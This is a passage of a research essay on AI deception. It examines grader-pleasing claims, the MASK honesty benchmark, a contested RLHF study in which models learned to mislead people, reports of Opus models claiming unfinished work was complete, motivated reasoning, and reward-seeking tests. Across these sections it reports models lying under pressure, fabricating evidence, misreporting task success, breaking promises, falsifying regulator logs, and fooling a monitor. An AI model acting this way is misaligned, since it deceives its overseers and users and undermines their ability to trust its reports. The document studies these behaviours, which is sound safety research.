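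The fireflies' case differs because receivers in nature can evolve better defences, and a deceptive signal often becomes less effective as it spreads. The student faced the same judge throughout training, and that judge didn't learn from its mistakes. If anything, this difference strengthens the argument, since nothing on the judge's side limited the boasts.

### Misled or merely triggered

The premise that the grader formed a false belief is much weaker. In the arithmetic experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the word "python" triggered the reward, and we need not suppose that the grader believed anything about the arithmetic.

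Chen and colleagues stretch the idea of a receiver a long way. In one of their examples, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. They treat the reward function as the receiver of a signal. But a reward function has no beliefs, so it is hard to see how the agent could have given it a false one.

A language-model judge is a less clear case. It might represent the derivation as present, in which case the claim misled it. It might represent the derivation as missing but apply a lax standard. Or certain words might make it answer "true" without it representing the derivation as either present or missing.

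Wang and colleagues' stricter grading prompt lists several tricks that probably work in different ways. One is claiming without support that a response is complete or correct. This works like testimony, so it could give a judge a false belief. Another is repeating a criterion's words without the required content, which looks more like a trigger. The outlines are harder to classify, because the judge may have mistaken an instruction to give an example for an actual example, or may have responded only to the familiar words.

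Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis of undeserved credit suggests that graders fail in more than one way. Treating something absent as present looks like a false belief, while giving credit when only half of a two-part criterion is met looks more like leniency.

Researchers could test whether a judge believes a claim or only reacts to certain words by changing the wording. A judge that believes the claim should respond in much the same way to any paraphrase that would convince a careful reader, while one that only reacts to the words might also give credit for "this response does *not* meet the rubric criteria". Researchers could also ask the judge, right after it gives credit, which lines contain the derivation.

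One of the accounts of misinformation that Artiga and Paternotte's 2017 definition allows makes the premise easier to defend. On that account, a state is misinformative if it comes from a mechanism whose function is to produce it under certain conditions, and those conditions don't hold. The judge's function is to output "true" when an answer meets a criterion. If it outputs "true" for a missing derivation, the output is itself misinformation, whatever happened inside the judge.

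This looser reading makes the premise almost automatically true. But a buggy script that accepts a wrong number would then also count as misled, and "deception" would cover nearly every way of getting undeserved credit from a grader. The stricter reading seems more useful because it separates a claim that gives a judge a false belief, which may well do the same to a person, from a trigger word, which may affect only that judge.

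### What earned the reward

Even if the judge formed a false belief, that belief may not have earned the reward. Reinforcement learning gives the whole answer one score, so it can reinforce a sentence that did nothing to raise the score, as long as the sentence often appears in answers that score well for other reasons. A useless gene can spread the same way when it sits next to a useful one. An answer's claim to be at least 7,000 words long may have spread like this. Any false belief the claim caused would then be a side effect, not the reason the claim was reinforced.

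The regrading experiment suggests that the boasts mattered, but the new instructions required the judge to quote supporting text as well as discount the boasts. Having to quote text might make a judge mark more strictly even if the answers contained no boasts.

A better test would keep the judge's instructions the same and edit the answers. Researchers could replace the derivation claim with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the score falls, the claim was raising it. They could then restore the claim and tell the judge that the derivation is missing. If the gain in score disappears, it probably depended on the judge's false belief that the derivation was there. If the gain remains, leniency or a trigger is the better explanation. Repeating this at several points in training would show whether the claim spread because of that false belief.

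Without such tests, it is plausible but unproven that the derivation claim is functionally deceptive. It is doubtful that the claim about length is, and triggers or leniency could easily explain the outlines.

It is also unclear whether a reward benefits the model. Training changes the model's weights so that some outputs become more common, but it isn't obvious that becoming more boastful, for example, is good for the model. Chen and colleagues require the sender to gain something, and they count things like positive evaluations and continued use. Artiga and Paternotte require only that the signal was selected because it misleads. Their definition is easier to apply to language models because nobody has to decide what is in a model's interest. If "advantage" just means a higher score, though, the two definitions agree on this point.

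Another problem is whether the derivation claim also deceives people who later use the model. If the claim became common because it misled the judge, then misleading the judge is its function. A user who believes it is also misinformed, but misleading users played no part in making it common. Artiga and Paternotte's 2017 definition requires a misinformative state without specifying whose, so it doesn't settle the question. The problem doesn't arise in the shopping experiment, because the customers supplied the ratings.

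### The boundary with bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that chatbots bullshit. In response, Chen and colleagues distinguish deception from bullshit, in which any gain to the model is incidental. On their account, a deceptive model has learned to produce a signal that reliably causes a false belief that benefits the model, and the pattern persists across contexts.

On this account, grader-pleasing can be deception because it is learned. If training reinforced an unsupported claim because graders believed it, the gain from their belief is not incidental, and the claim counts as deception rather than bullshit, however little the model's claims depend on the truth. Chen and colleagues similarly say that if indifference to truth consistently makes a model's answers more engaging, and this leads to wider use, the pattern "exhibits the functional characteristics of deception".

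But Frankfurt's bullshitters can gain through skill as well as by accident. An advertiser may learn over many years which slogans sell cigarettes without ever caring whether the slogans are true. Under Chen and colleagues' boundary, the advertiser would stop being a bullshitter after learning which slogans work.

It seems better to treat bullshit and functional deception as answers to different questions. Whether a claim is bullshit depends on how the speaker comes to make it, particularly whether its truth makes any difference. Functional deception is instead a matter of why claims of that kind became common. An assistant that praises every product because customers believed its praise and rated the assistant highly is both bullshitting and functionally deceptive. Selection for misleading a grader could equally produce overconfidence or deliberate lying, so it doesn't rule out any of the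 other classifications.

### Three ways to use the word

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to bring about some outcome other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require the system to have literal beliefs or goals, but the false beliefs it causes must be systematically related to an outcome that its training or operation promotes.

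Park and colleagues describe digital agents that learned to play dead during a test designed to eliminate variants that replicated too quickly. They also describe Meta's system CICERO, whose infrastructure failed for ten minutes during a game of *Diplomacy*. When a human player asked where it had been, CICERO said that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues think that goals explain CICERO's behaviour well, but they would call the behaviour deceptive even if CICERO had no goals.

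Shi and colleagues call deception "behavioral" when it is a side effect of training and "strategic" when it serves a goal. Suppose a model outputs the claim that strong clinical evidence supports using a supplement to treat anxiety. The deception is behavioral if the model lacked accurate information and produced a plausible sentence, or if it had access to negative evidence but agreed with the user because training rewarded agreement. It is strategic if the model aims to keep the user engaged and makes the claim because the false belief serves that aim. Shi and colleagues describe a spectrum, so one output can have both kinds of cause.

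| Case | Chen and colleagues | Park and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model invents a citation because it lacks the information | Not deception | Not learned deception | Behavioral deception |
| Training reinforces a claim because graders believed it | Deception | Deception | Behavioral deception |
| A model chooses a claim because it represents that misleading someone will serve its goal | Deception | Deception | Strategic deception |

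Much of this disagreement is verbal, since all three groups could agree on what happened in each row and still label it differently. The word "strategic" is especially confusing because Chen and colleagues apply it to any false signal that follows its payoff, recurs and affects the receiver, while Shi and colleagues reserve it for the goal-directed kind. Chen and colleagues could therefore call the physics student's claim strategic and Shi and colleagues could call it behavioral, without disagreeing about the student.

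Whichever word people choose, there is still a factual question of whether the claim spread because it gave the judge a false belief. It could also have spread because the judge was lenient, because it triggered a higher grade without misleading the judge, or because it tended to appear in good answers. Researchers could investigate this by editing answers and regrading them, without examining the student's internals.

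The other question is whether the trained student represents that the derivation is missing and that the judge will probably believe it is there. Its training history can't settle this, because selection can produce a well-aimed deceptive signal in an animal that represents neither the truth nor what its audience believes. Selection alone would also make boasting closely match reward during training. Changing the prompt's description of the reader while keeping the student's weights fixed would at least rule out selection during the test as the explanation for any change in its boasting.

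## Whether the model knows its claim is unsupported

The physics student's claim was an error if it mistook its list of headings for a derivation, even if the claim misled the judge. A mistake doesn't explain the claim if the student internally represented the derivation as missing but claimed to have given one. Evidence about what a model knows can therefore distinguish some of the classifications, but not all of them.

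| Classification | What the model knows about its claim |
|---|---|
| Miscalibration (wrong credence) | It takes the claim to be better supported than it is |
| Miscalibration (excessive assertion) | Its credence is accurate, but its wording is more confident |
| Bullshit | It may or may not know, but knowing makes no difference to what it claims |
| Intentional deception | It believes the claim is false or misleading |
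| Functional deception | It may or may not know, because only the reason training kept the claim matters |

Evidence that a model knew its claim was unsupported would rule out miscalibration, but it wouldn't prove deception, because a bullshitter can know the truth and ignore it. If the evidence showed that the model didn't know, that would count heavily against intentional deception.

A model might know that a claim is false, or it might know only that it has no evidence for the claim, like someone guessing a stranger's birthday. Either kind of knowledge would matter here.

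Researchers look for signs that a model knows its claim is unsupported in three main ways. They repeat the question in a setting that gives the model no reason to answer falsely, ask the model directly about what it has just done, or read its internal activations.

### Asking again without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test of the first kind. It uses essentially the traditional definition of lying and distinguishes lying from inaccuracy, which is having a false belief. A model can therefore be honest and still be wrong, or be dishonest despite being well informed.

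Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, for example in a press statement.
2. Separate, neutral prompts ask for the fact three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, two more questions about related details check that the belief is stable.
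3. A language model converts each response into a position on the proposition, and a program compares the positions.

A response counts as a lie if the model takes a position under pressure that contradicts its belief, but not if the model avoids taking a position or has no consistent belief.

Models of early 2025 often lied. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

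Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o about its earlier answers after removing the pressure to lie. Its reports of whether it had lied matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

Scores have since risen a lot for at least some models. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 private examples, the top two models avoid lying roughly 96% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning on does so 95.3% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation, gives 95.4% for both Claude Mythos Preview and the older Opus 4.5. But newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because in some situations it more often goes along with system prompts that call for claims it knows to be false.

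*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* (2026) is a preview of one person's rerun of the test. Most of the seven newer models in it fit the old pattern, in which honesty falls as computing power rises, but two were much more honest than that pattern would predict. If these results hold up, honesty probably depends more on how developers train a model than on its size.

The headline score is the share of responses that aren't lies, so a model could improve it by becoming more evasive or less consistent, as *smarter models lie less* points out. Scale Labs puts evasions and missing beliefs together at roughly 25% to 35% of responses. At those rates, a model that scored 96% would have openly told the truth in only 61% to 71% of cases. Evasion may be a good response to pressure to lie, but a response isn't honest just because the model has no stable belief to contradict.

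Ren and colleagues wrote examples in which a false statement could plausibly mislead someone, but their test doesn't check for intent either. Some of the prompts ask for the false statement outright, including about half of those on disinformation. A model that complies may be following an instruction or playing a part. This can still be deception, as with the salesperson who reads from a dishonest script, but it differs from overclaiming that training rewarded and no one asked for.

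The same method could work for the missing derivation. Researchers could give a fresh copy of the student the original answer and ask it to quote the derivation. If it quoted the headings, the original claim could well have been a mistake. If it replied that there was no derivation, the student could evidently tell this from the text, although it might not have done so while writing. Researchers could also ask about answers that do contain a derivation, to check whether the student tends to reply that there is none regardless of the text.

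### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks and then paid people to check the results. The experiment seemed to show that ordinary training teaches models to fool people.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models. The task-specific one predicted people's judgments of such arguments, and the general one predicted the preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models.

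In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model was rewarded only for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This was meant to imitate people, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

The people who checked the reading answers had the story and three minutes for each answer. The programmers had ten minutes to check each program. None of them knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

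| Task and reward | Rise in approval | All judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The last column covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

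Wen and colleagues report that the model invented evidence even before RLHF, but some of it was nonsensical, and its arguments sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the invented evidence was more persuasive and the arguments were more consistent. The model's programs also became harder to read, so people relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

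Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the errors with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. They trained it on a "yes" and a "no" to the question of whether the model was a helpful AI, each labelled true or false according to whether it was the honest answer. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where 50% is chance, at detecting faulty code from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On the model trained with RLHF, even the best version of the probe did little better than chance.

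This failure has at least three possible explanations. The model may have known that its output was wrong in a form the probe couldn't read. The probe may have learned something that has little to do with correctness. Or the model may not have represented whether its output was correct. A sleeper agent has to detect its trigger to behave differently, so its activations must reflect whether the trigger is there, but a model can write a buggy program without representing the bug. Researchers have found readable estimates of accuracy inside other models, so the third explanation isn't true of models in general, but we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is true of this one.

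A successful probe would show that the activations contain the information, but not that the information affects what the model writes. To test for an effect, researchers would have to alter the relevant activations and see whether the claim changes.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report two serious problems in the reading experiment's code, which they found when they set out to build on the experiment. The model under training received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. The reward model received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

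GPT-4o read each story in full and in its shortened form, and judged whether the shortened form was enough to answer the question. It found that the shortened form was not enough for 88.6% of the training stories and 86.4% of the validation stories. GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly from the full stories, so it was a reasonable judge of this.

When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases. If the right answers are evenly split between A and B, a model that always gives the same letter will be right half the time. The original model was about that accurate after training. By their account, a model in this position could do little better than guess and then support the guess with made-up quotations and facts.

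They then ran a corrected version in which both the model and the reward model saw the full story. They used a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, because Llama 2 couldn't process such long texts. They also asked the model to reason before answering and gave the reward model a more detailed prompt, which explained how to treat quotations that didn't match the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

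| Setup | Accuracy after RLHF | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompts, stories cut | about 50% | Yes |
| New model and prompts, stories cut | close to chance | No |
| New model and prompts, full stories | 72% | No |

In the middle row, where the stories were cut again, the new model learned very little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. So the cuts explain why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but they don't fully explain why accuracy originally fell as reward rose. That fall also depended on the older model, the prompts or both. Chandna and colleagues didn't have the computing power to separate these, since each run took eight large processors about three days.

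The re-examination also covers only part of the original study. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the tests with people, and they retrained a model only for the reading task with the general reward. The task-specific reward model was missing the same information, so they expect the same problem there. For programming, they found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they didn't retrain the programming model and would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of that result. They also don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

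The original researchers responded that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They wanted to see what a model learns from weak supervision, and they never prompted it to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that cutting long texts is common outside the richest laboratories, and that a reward model that doesn't see the story is a fair stand-in for people who don't have time to read it.

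The last argument is only partly convincing. The people in the study had the story, though only for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people whose judgments it was supposed to represent. Their time limit also doesn't justify withholding the story from the model that has to answer the question. The response is stronger on what counts as intentional. Nobody asked the model to fabricate anything, and people with access to the stories approved more of its wrong answers. This is good evidence that training with a badly informed grader can produce convincing falsehoods, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF does.

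It is even weaker evidence that the model concealed something. In most cases, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer from the text it had, so if it chose B and argued for B, it wasn't hiding a belief that the answer was A. A model can learn to fabricate support for a guess without knowing the right answer, and people may find that support very persuasive.

In principle, the model could still have known that an invented quotation wasn't in the text it received. But it had learned the task by imitating earlier arguments. If those arguments quoted parts of the stories that were later cut, imitation would have taught the model to quote passages it couldn't see as a normal part of the task. Asking it whether each quotation appeared in its text would have been a useful test.

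The shopping assistants and the physics student, unlike this model, had the information to check their claims. The missing stories are therefore a reason to doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows concealment, but they don't excuse the claim about the derivation.

### Asking whether the work is finished

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes giving long, difficult tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The models, especially Opus 4.5, often skipped the harder parts and then reported that they had finished. When he asked whether they had followed the full instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

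In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert some code to run asynchronously, which lets a program do other things while it waits. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually converted the code, it replied that it hadn't.

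In another case, a model ran a script to set up some new machines, received errors showing that the script had failed, and then reported that the task was done. The model already had evidence of the failure when it wrote the report, so a lack of information can't explain its claim.

Other admissions are harder to interpret, because a question can prompt a check that the model hadn't yet made. One model built a faulty dataset and showed Greenblatt a sample without mentioning any problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately identified the fault, but it may not have noticed the fault until then. Asking a model to look for issues also sometimes made it assume that there was one, and on one occasion it repeatedly asked him where the nonexistent problem was. Asking the same questions after tasks that the model had completed would therefore help. If it often denied finishing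 those too, its admissions would be weak evidence of what it knew.

Greenblatt writes that he hasn't seen these models "lie directly, clearly, and in an obviously intentional way", though one of his examples comes close. He set up a check that let a model stop only after it wrote a sentence stating that it had thoroughly completed the task and its checklist. The model sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true, which he calls "clearly a lie". But because the sentence was required, the model may have written it more to end the session than to report on its work.

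Greenblatt uses "apparent-success-seeking" to mean a model's general tendency to appear to have done well across many kinds of tasks, possibly at the expense of other aims. It resembles reward-seeking, but the model pursues the appearance of success instead of the reward itself. He suspects, though he says this is speculation, that most of it comes from motivated reasoning and a jumble of drives and heuristics that worked in training, rather than from active planning to look successful.

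One reader replied that Greenblatt's account understates the problem. The reader argued that the models are simply trying as hard as they can to do what training would have rewarded, and that this explains everything Greenblatt saw without appealing to subconscious drives. It does explain a lot, including why models mostly skipped the parts that were hard to check. But Greenblatt also blames badly designed rewards. The two disagree about whether those rewards produced a single aim or a collection of habits that usually have the same effect, and training could have produced either.

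The models' ready admissions when questioned may be only weak evidence that their unsupported claims come from habit. A model determined to look successful would have a reason to keep up the story, but training may also have rewarded candid answers to users' direct questions. Greenblatt noticed that models responded much better to a hint from a human user than to criticism from an AI reviewer, which they often answered with excuses. That difference could come from a habit of deferring to users or from an accurate sense of whose opinion counts.

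All this is one researcher's experience, and he warns that his tasks were unusually hard, long and difficult to check. Other people told him the problems were less severe in OpenAI's Codex. He also thought it about 70% likely that developers would greatly reduce these particular behaviours within a year. His examples are useful mainly for showing what such a failure can look like in practice.

Greenblatt's observations also show that a high score on MASK doesn't guarantee that a model will report its own work accurately. Opus 4.5 avoided lying on that benchmark 95.4% of the time, but it repeatedly gave Greenblatt a false impression of what it had done. The results don't conflict, because MASK applies pressure through the prompt and counts only explicit falsehoods. In much of what Greenblatt describes, the model left out a failure or mentioned it where a reader was likely to miss it.

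### Reasoning towards a fixed conclusion

Greenblatt often saw models make excuses, such as a lack of time when there was no deadline. He couldn't tell whether the models believed them. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, produced similar behaviour under controlled conditions. They study motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner starts from the conclusion that will be rewarded and then finds steps to justify it.

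The researchers trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and training used the highest-scoring ones as examples to follow and the lowest-scoring ones as examples to avoid. For most tasks, the score depended only on the answer and on whether the response followed a set format. Each of the five settings rewarded a different tendency: complying with harmful requests, choosing safe options, choosing risky options, taking a payoff now, or waiting for a larger one.

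Each model then received a "constitution", a list of principles in the system prompt that called for the opposite behaviour. Over ten rounds of training, models in all five settings followed the constitution less and increasingly twisted its principles to fit what they did. One model, whose constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, took the smaller immediate payoff and reasoned that it might not need the larger one in a year. Another, trained to comply with harmful requests, concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people into fighting racism.

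The most persuasive result comes from training one model to prefer safe options and another to prefer risky ones, using the same set of choices. Each model found reasons to ignore a constitution that favoured the opposite preference. Their reasons depended much more on their training than on the merits of the choices.

To measure this, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate each piece of reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). One of them rated 50 examples by hand. These ratings matched the model's exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. When they reduced the scale to genuine or motivated, Cohen's kappa was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

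The raters' agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Both raters could compare the reasoning with the constitution, so both could have inferred that it was motivated from the model's disobedience. The two measures did rise closely together, however. A stricter check would test whether raters could distinguish these arguments from ones an untrained model wrote for the same conclusion.

The main prompts may also have encouraged rationalization because, except on the harmful requests, they told the models to state their preferred answer before working through the principles. When the prompt only told the models to follow the constitution, they complied more often. Motivated reasoning still usually increased with training under this prompt, though less smoothly. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one small model, and the training consistently opposed the later instructions.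 A real model's training would probably be much more mixed.

They also found that motivated reasoning can persuade a small monitoring model to approve answers that it would otherwise have rejected.

### Sincere, self-deceived or deceptive

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning is faithful if it accurately records how the model reached its answer, even if that process was biased. In their words, faithfulness is about whether a model "says what it thinks", while motivated reasoning is about whether it "thinks what it wants to think". A written rationalization might therefore be completely faithful, or it might be a performance that changes the reader's mind but not the model's own credence.

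Measuring the model's credence in its claim before and after it reasons would be one way to find out whether it knows the claim is unsupported. Suppose a model claims its constitution permits its answer, when the constitution clearly doesn't. The table gives invented credences in that claim.

| What is happening | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | 0.9 | 0.9 |
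| Self-persuasion | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning for show | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Howe and Carroll didn't take these measurements, so their results don't show which of the three their models were doing.

A model that has persuaded itself of a claim is sincere when it makes the claim, because the claim matches its credence. It doesn't believe the claim is false, so on the usual definitions it is neither lying nor intentionally deceiving anyone. It may still be self-deceived, which depends on how it came to have that credence.

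Training could make a model more likely to write arguments for one conclusion, and its credence could then follow those arguments. The model could deceive itself in this way without the apparent paradox of knowing the truth and hiding it from itself.

A large change in credence isn't enough to show self-deception, since good reasoning changes credences too. A model is deceiving itself if it would have rejected equally weak reasons for the opposite conclusion. Howe and Carroll's results from two models trained on safe and risky choices suggest that the models often would have.

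Reasoning that is only for show could be bullshit or intentional deception. It is deception if the model writes it to convince the reader of something the model doesn't believe.

When a model persuades itself, its claims still match its credences, but those credences no longer follow the evidence. The Bullshit Index could then be close to zero, and the behaviour would look like ordinary miscalibration, even though the model was indifferent to truth when forming its credences. Researchers could tell the two apart by changing which conclusion is rewarded. A motivated error should shift towards the newly rewarded conclusion, while an ordinary error should stay much the same.

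People who deceive themselves also tend to avoid evidence that might upset their beliefs, and Greenblatt saw something similar in models. They were reluctant to test whether a whole program worked and preferred narrow tests they could be confident of passing. This might suggest that they had some idea of where the faults were. But he also offers a simpler explanation. Failed tests went with low rewards in training, and a model could learn to avoid difficult tests from that alone, without any idea of whether its program was faulty.

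Writing that the full derivation was covered may have raised the physics student's credence that its response met the criteria, even without any separate reasoning. A model reads its own earlier text as it writes, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own. If the student's credence rose this way, its claim about the criteria could be sincere even if its claim about the derivation was not. Researchers could check by deleting the sentence about the derivation and measuring the student's credence again.

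Asking the model whether its claim is supported might not reveal what it knows. A model that knows its claim is unsupported may admit it, as Opus 4.5 often did, but a model that has persuaded itself will probably repeat the claim. It would be better to ask a copy of the model that has the evidence but hasn't read the model's argument for the claim.

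## Whether the claim depends on what the grader is thought to reward

A model might make an unsupported claim, such as saying that its work is complete, out of habit or because it expects the grader to reward the claim. One way to find out which is to change what the model believes the grader rewards. A model acting out of habit should still make the claim, while one that aims to please the grader should adjust its behaviour to fit the new belief.

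A model is reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a partly trained version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but a seemingly stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. Their definition applies whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

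A reward-seeker is usually hard to spot because graders mostly reward what users and developers want. When they do, a model that aims only to help the user will give the same answers as one that aims only to please the grader. Researchers can tell them apart only where the grader rewards something other than what the user wants.

### Why a note in the prompt isn't enough

The easiest test is to describe the grader in the prompt, which does not change the model's weights. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains why this works badly on capable models. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, gave models simple programming tasks with a note that the grader preferred one coding style and someone else preferred another. Models often ignored the note unless the prompt also told them to think about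 it.

The results also depended heavily on details of the prompt. When the note appeared in the user's message, GPT-5.5 favoured the grader over users by 40 percentage points and over OpenAI's leadership by 19. These figures fell to −5 and −9 when the researchers added a stray label that tends to make models reason about whether they are being tested.

A late o3 checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) considered that the task might be a test of whether it would obey a higher-ranking authority even if that lowered its grade. It then went against the stated grader. The model may have been trying to please a different grader, the one it imagined was running the test, even though its choice looks like indifference to the grader.

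A prompt could still be a reasonable way to test the physics student, which is much smaller and may be less suspicious. If a larger model doesn't follow the grader described in the prompt, that is poor evidence that it isn't reward-seeking.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training, using a method called synthetic document finetuning. It has four steps:

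1. Researchers describe a world in which some chosen fact is true, such as that OpenAI's grader rewards a certain coding style.
2. A language model breaks the description into individual facts.
3. It expands these facts into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
4. Researchers train the model under study to predict the text of the documents, much as in pretraining.

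The documents describe what graders and other authorities prefer. They leave out examples of AI models acting on those preferences, because the model under study could simply imitate the examples.

Most of the experiments used three choices of style in the programming language Python: building a list with a one-line expression called a comprehension or with a longer for-loop, using single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or letting the program stop. Neither option in a pair is more correct, so the model has little reason to switch unless it thinks somebody wants it to.

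Changing only the belief about the grader would leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions might infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early experiments, when a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned about a fictional EU regulation that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, so it wrote comprehensions.

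To prevent this, they gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The grader gap is then

gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where each rate is the share of answers that use comprehensions. These invented figures show how it works:

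| Model | Rate when the grader prefers comprehensions | Rate when users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Follows the grader | 95% | 15% | +80 points |
| Follows users | 15% | 95% | −80 points |
| Cares equally about both | 55% | 55% | 0 |

A positive gap is hard to explain as a fixed habit or as an attempt to serve the users. A gap of zero is less informative, because it could also come from a model that cares equally about both authorities, or from one that had learned the documents but didn't recall them while programming.

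Rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move, so Højmark and colleagues usually compare log-odds instead. The log-odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the gap is the difference between the two copies' log-odds.

### How the gap changed during o3's training

The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The authorities were OpenAI's grader, its leadership, users of language models, and the fictional EU law, which served as a control. The researchers made 36 altered copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three style choices and two directions, and tested them on 14 kinds of coding task.

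Between the earliest and latest checkpoints, the average gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew in the grader's favour, with an estimated probability of an increase of 1.000 in each case. The gaps among the other authorities changed much less, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to any authority they had read about.

The increase didn't appear clearly on every task. In programming tasks that involved an ethical dilemma, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.171. On a set of ordinary programming exercises, the probabilities for the three grader pairings ranged from 0.598 to 0.806. These probabilities account for chance variation in the models' answers but not for variation between training runs, since there was only one run.

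Later checkpoints also mentioned the documents' contents more often in their reasoning, so they might have followed the grader more only because they recalled its preferences more often. To check, Højmark and colleagues counted only answers whose reasoning correctly recalled at least one authority's preference and misstated none. The increase remained, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each grader pairing. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers on any of the ten tasks that involved a conflict over safety or honesty.

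On the other four tasks, the models' reasoning while programming mentioned the grader's preferences far more often than anyone else's. It hardly ever mentioned the other authorities' preferences, although the models could usually state them when asked directly. In many of the answers that sided with the grader, the model may therefore have thought only of the grader, rather than choosing it over anyone else. Such answers are still reward-seeking, but they are weaker evidence that the model would knowingly defy its developer.

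### Broken promises and falsified reports

Quotation marks have nothing to do with honesty, so Højmark and colleagues also made documents about agents that couldn't complete their task without violating a constraint. In one version, the grader rewarded secretly violating the constraint to complete the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted the agent to honestly admit failure. The other version reversed these preferences.

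They then gave the model a programming task that it could complete only with a restricted editing tool. To get the necessary access, it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. The table shows how often it made the promise and broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

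In log-odds, the difference is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

The late checkpoint's honesty depended more on the grader than the early checkpoint's did. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early checkpoint, so it wasn't simply less honest. One of its two copies broke its promise almost ten times as often as the other. A fixed habit of breaking or keeping promises can't explain that difference, since both copies came from the same checkpoint.

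The documents described situations much like this one, which probably made the beliefs easy to apply. But the same pattern appeared in Log Falsification, a task in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Changing the belief about the grader made a small difference to the early checkpoint and a large one to the late checkpoint.

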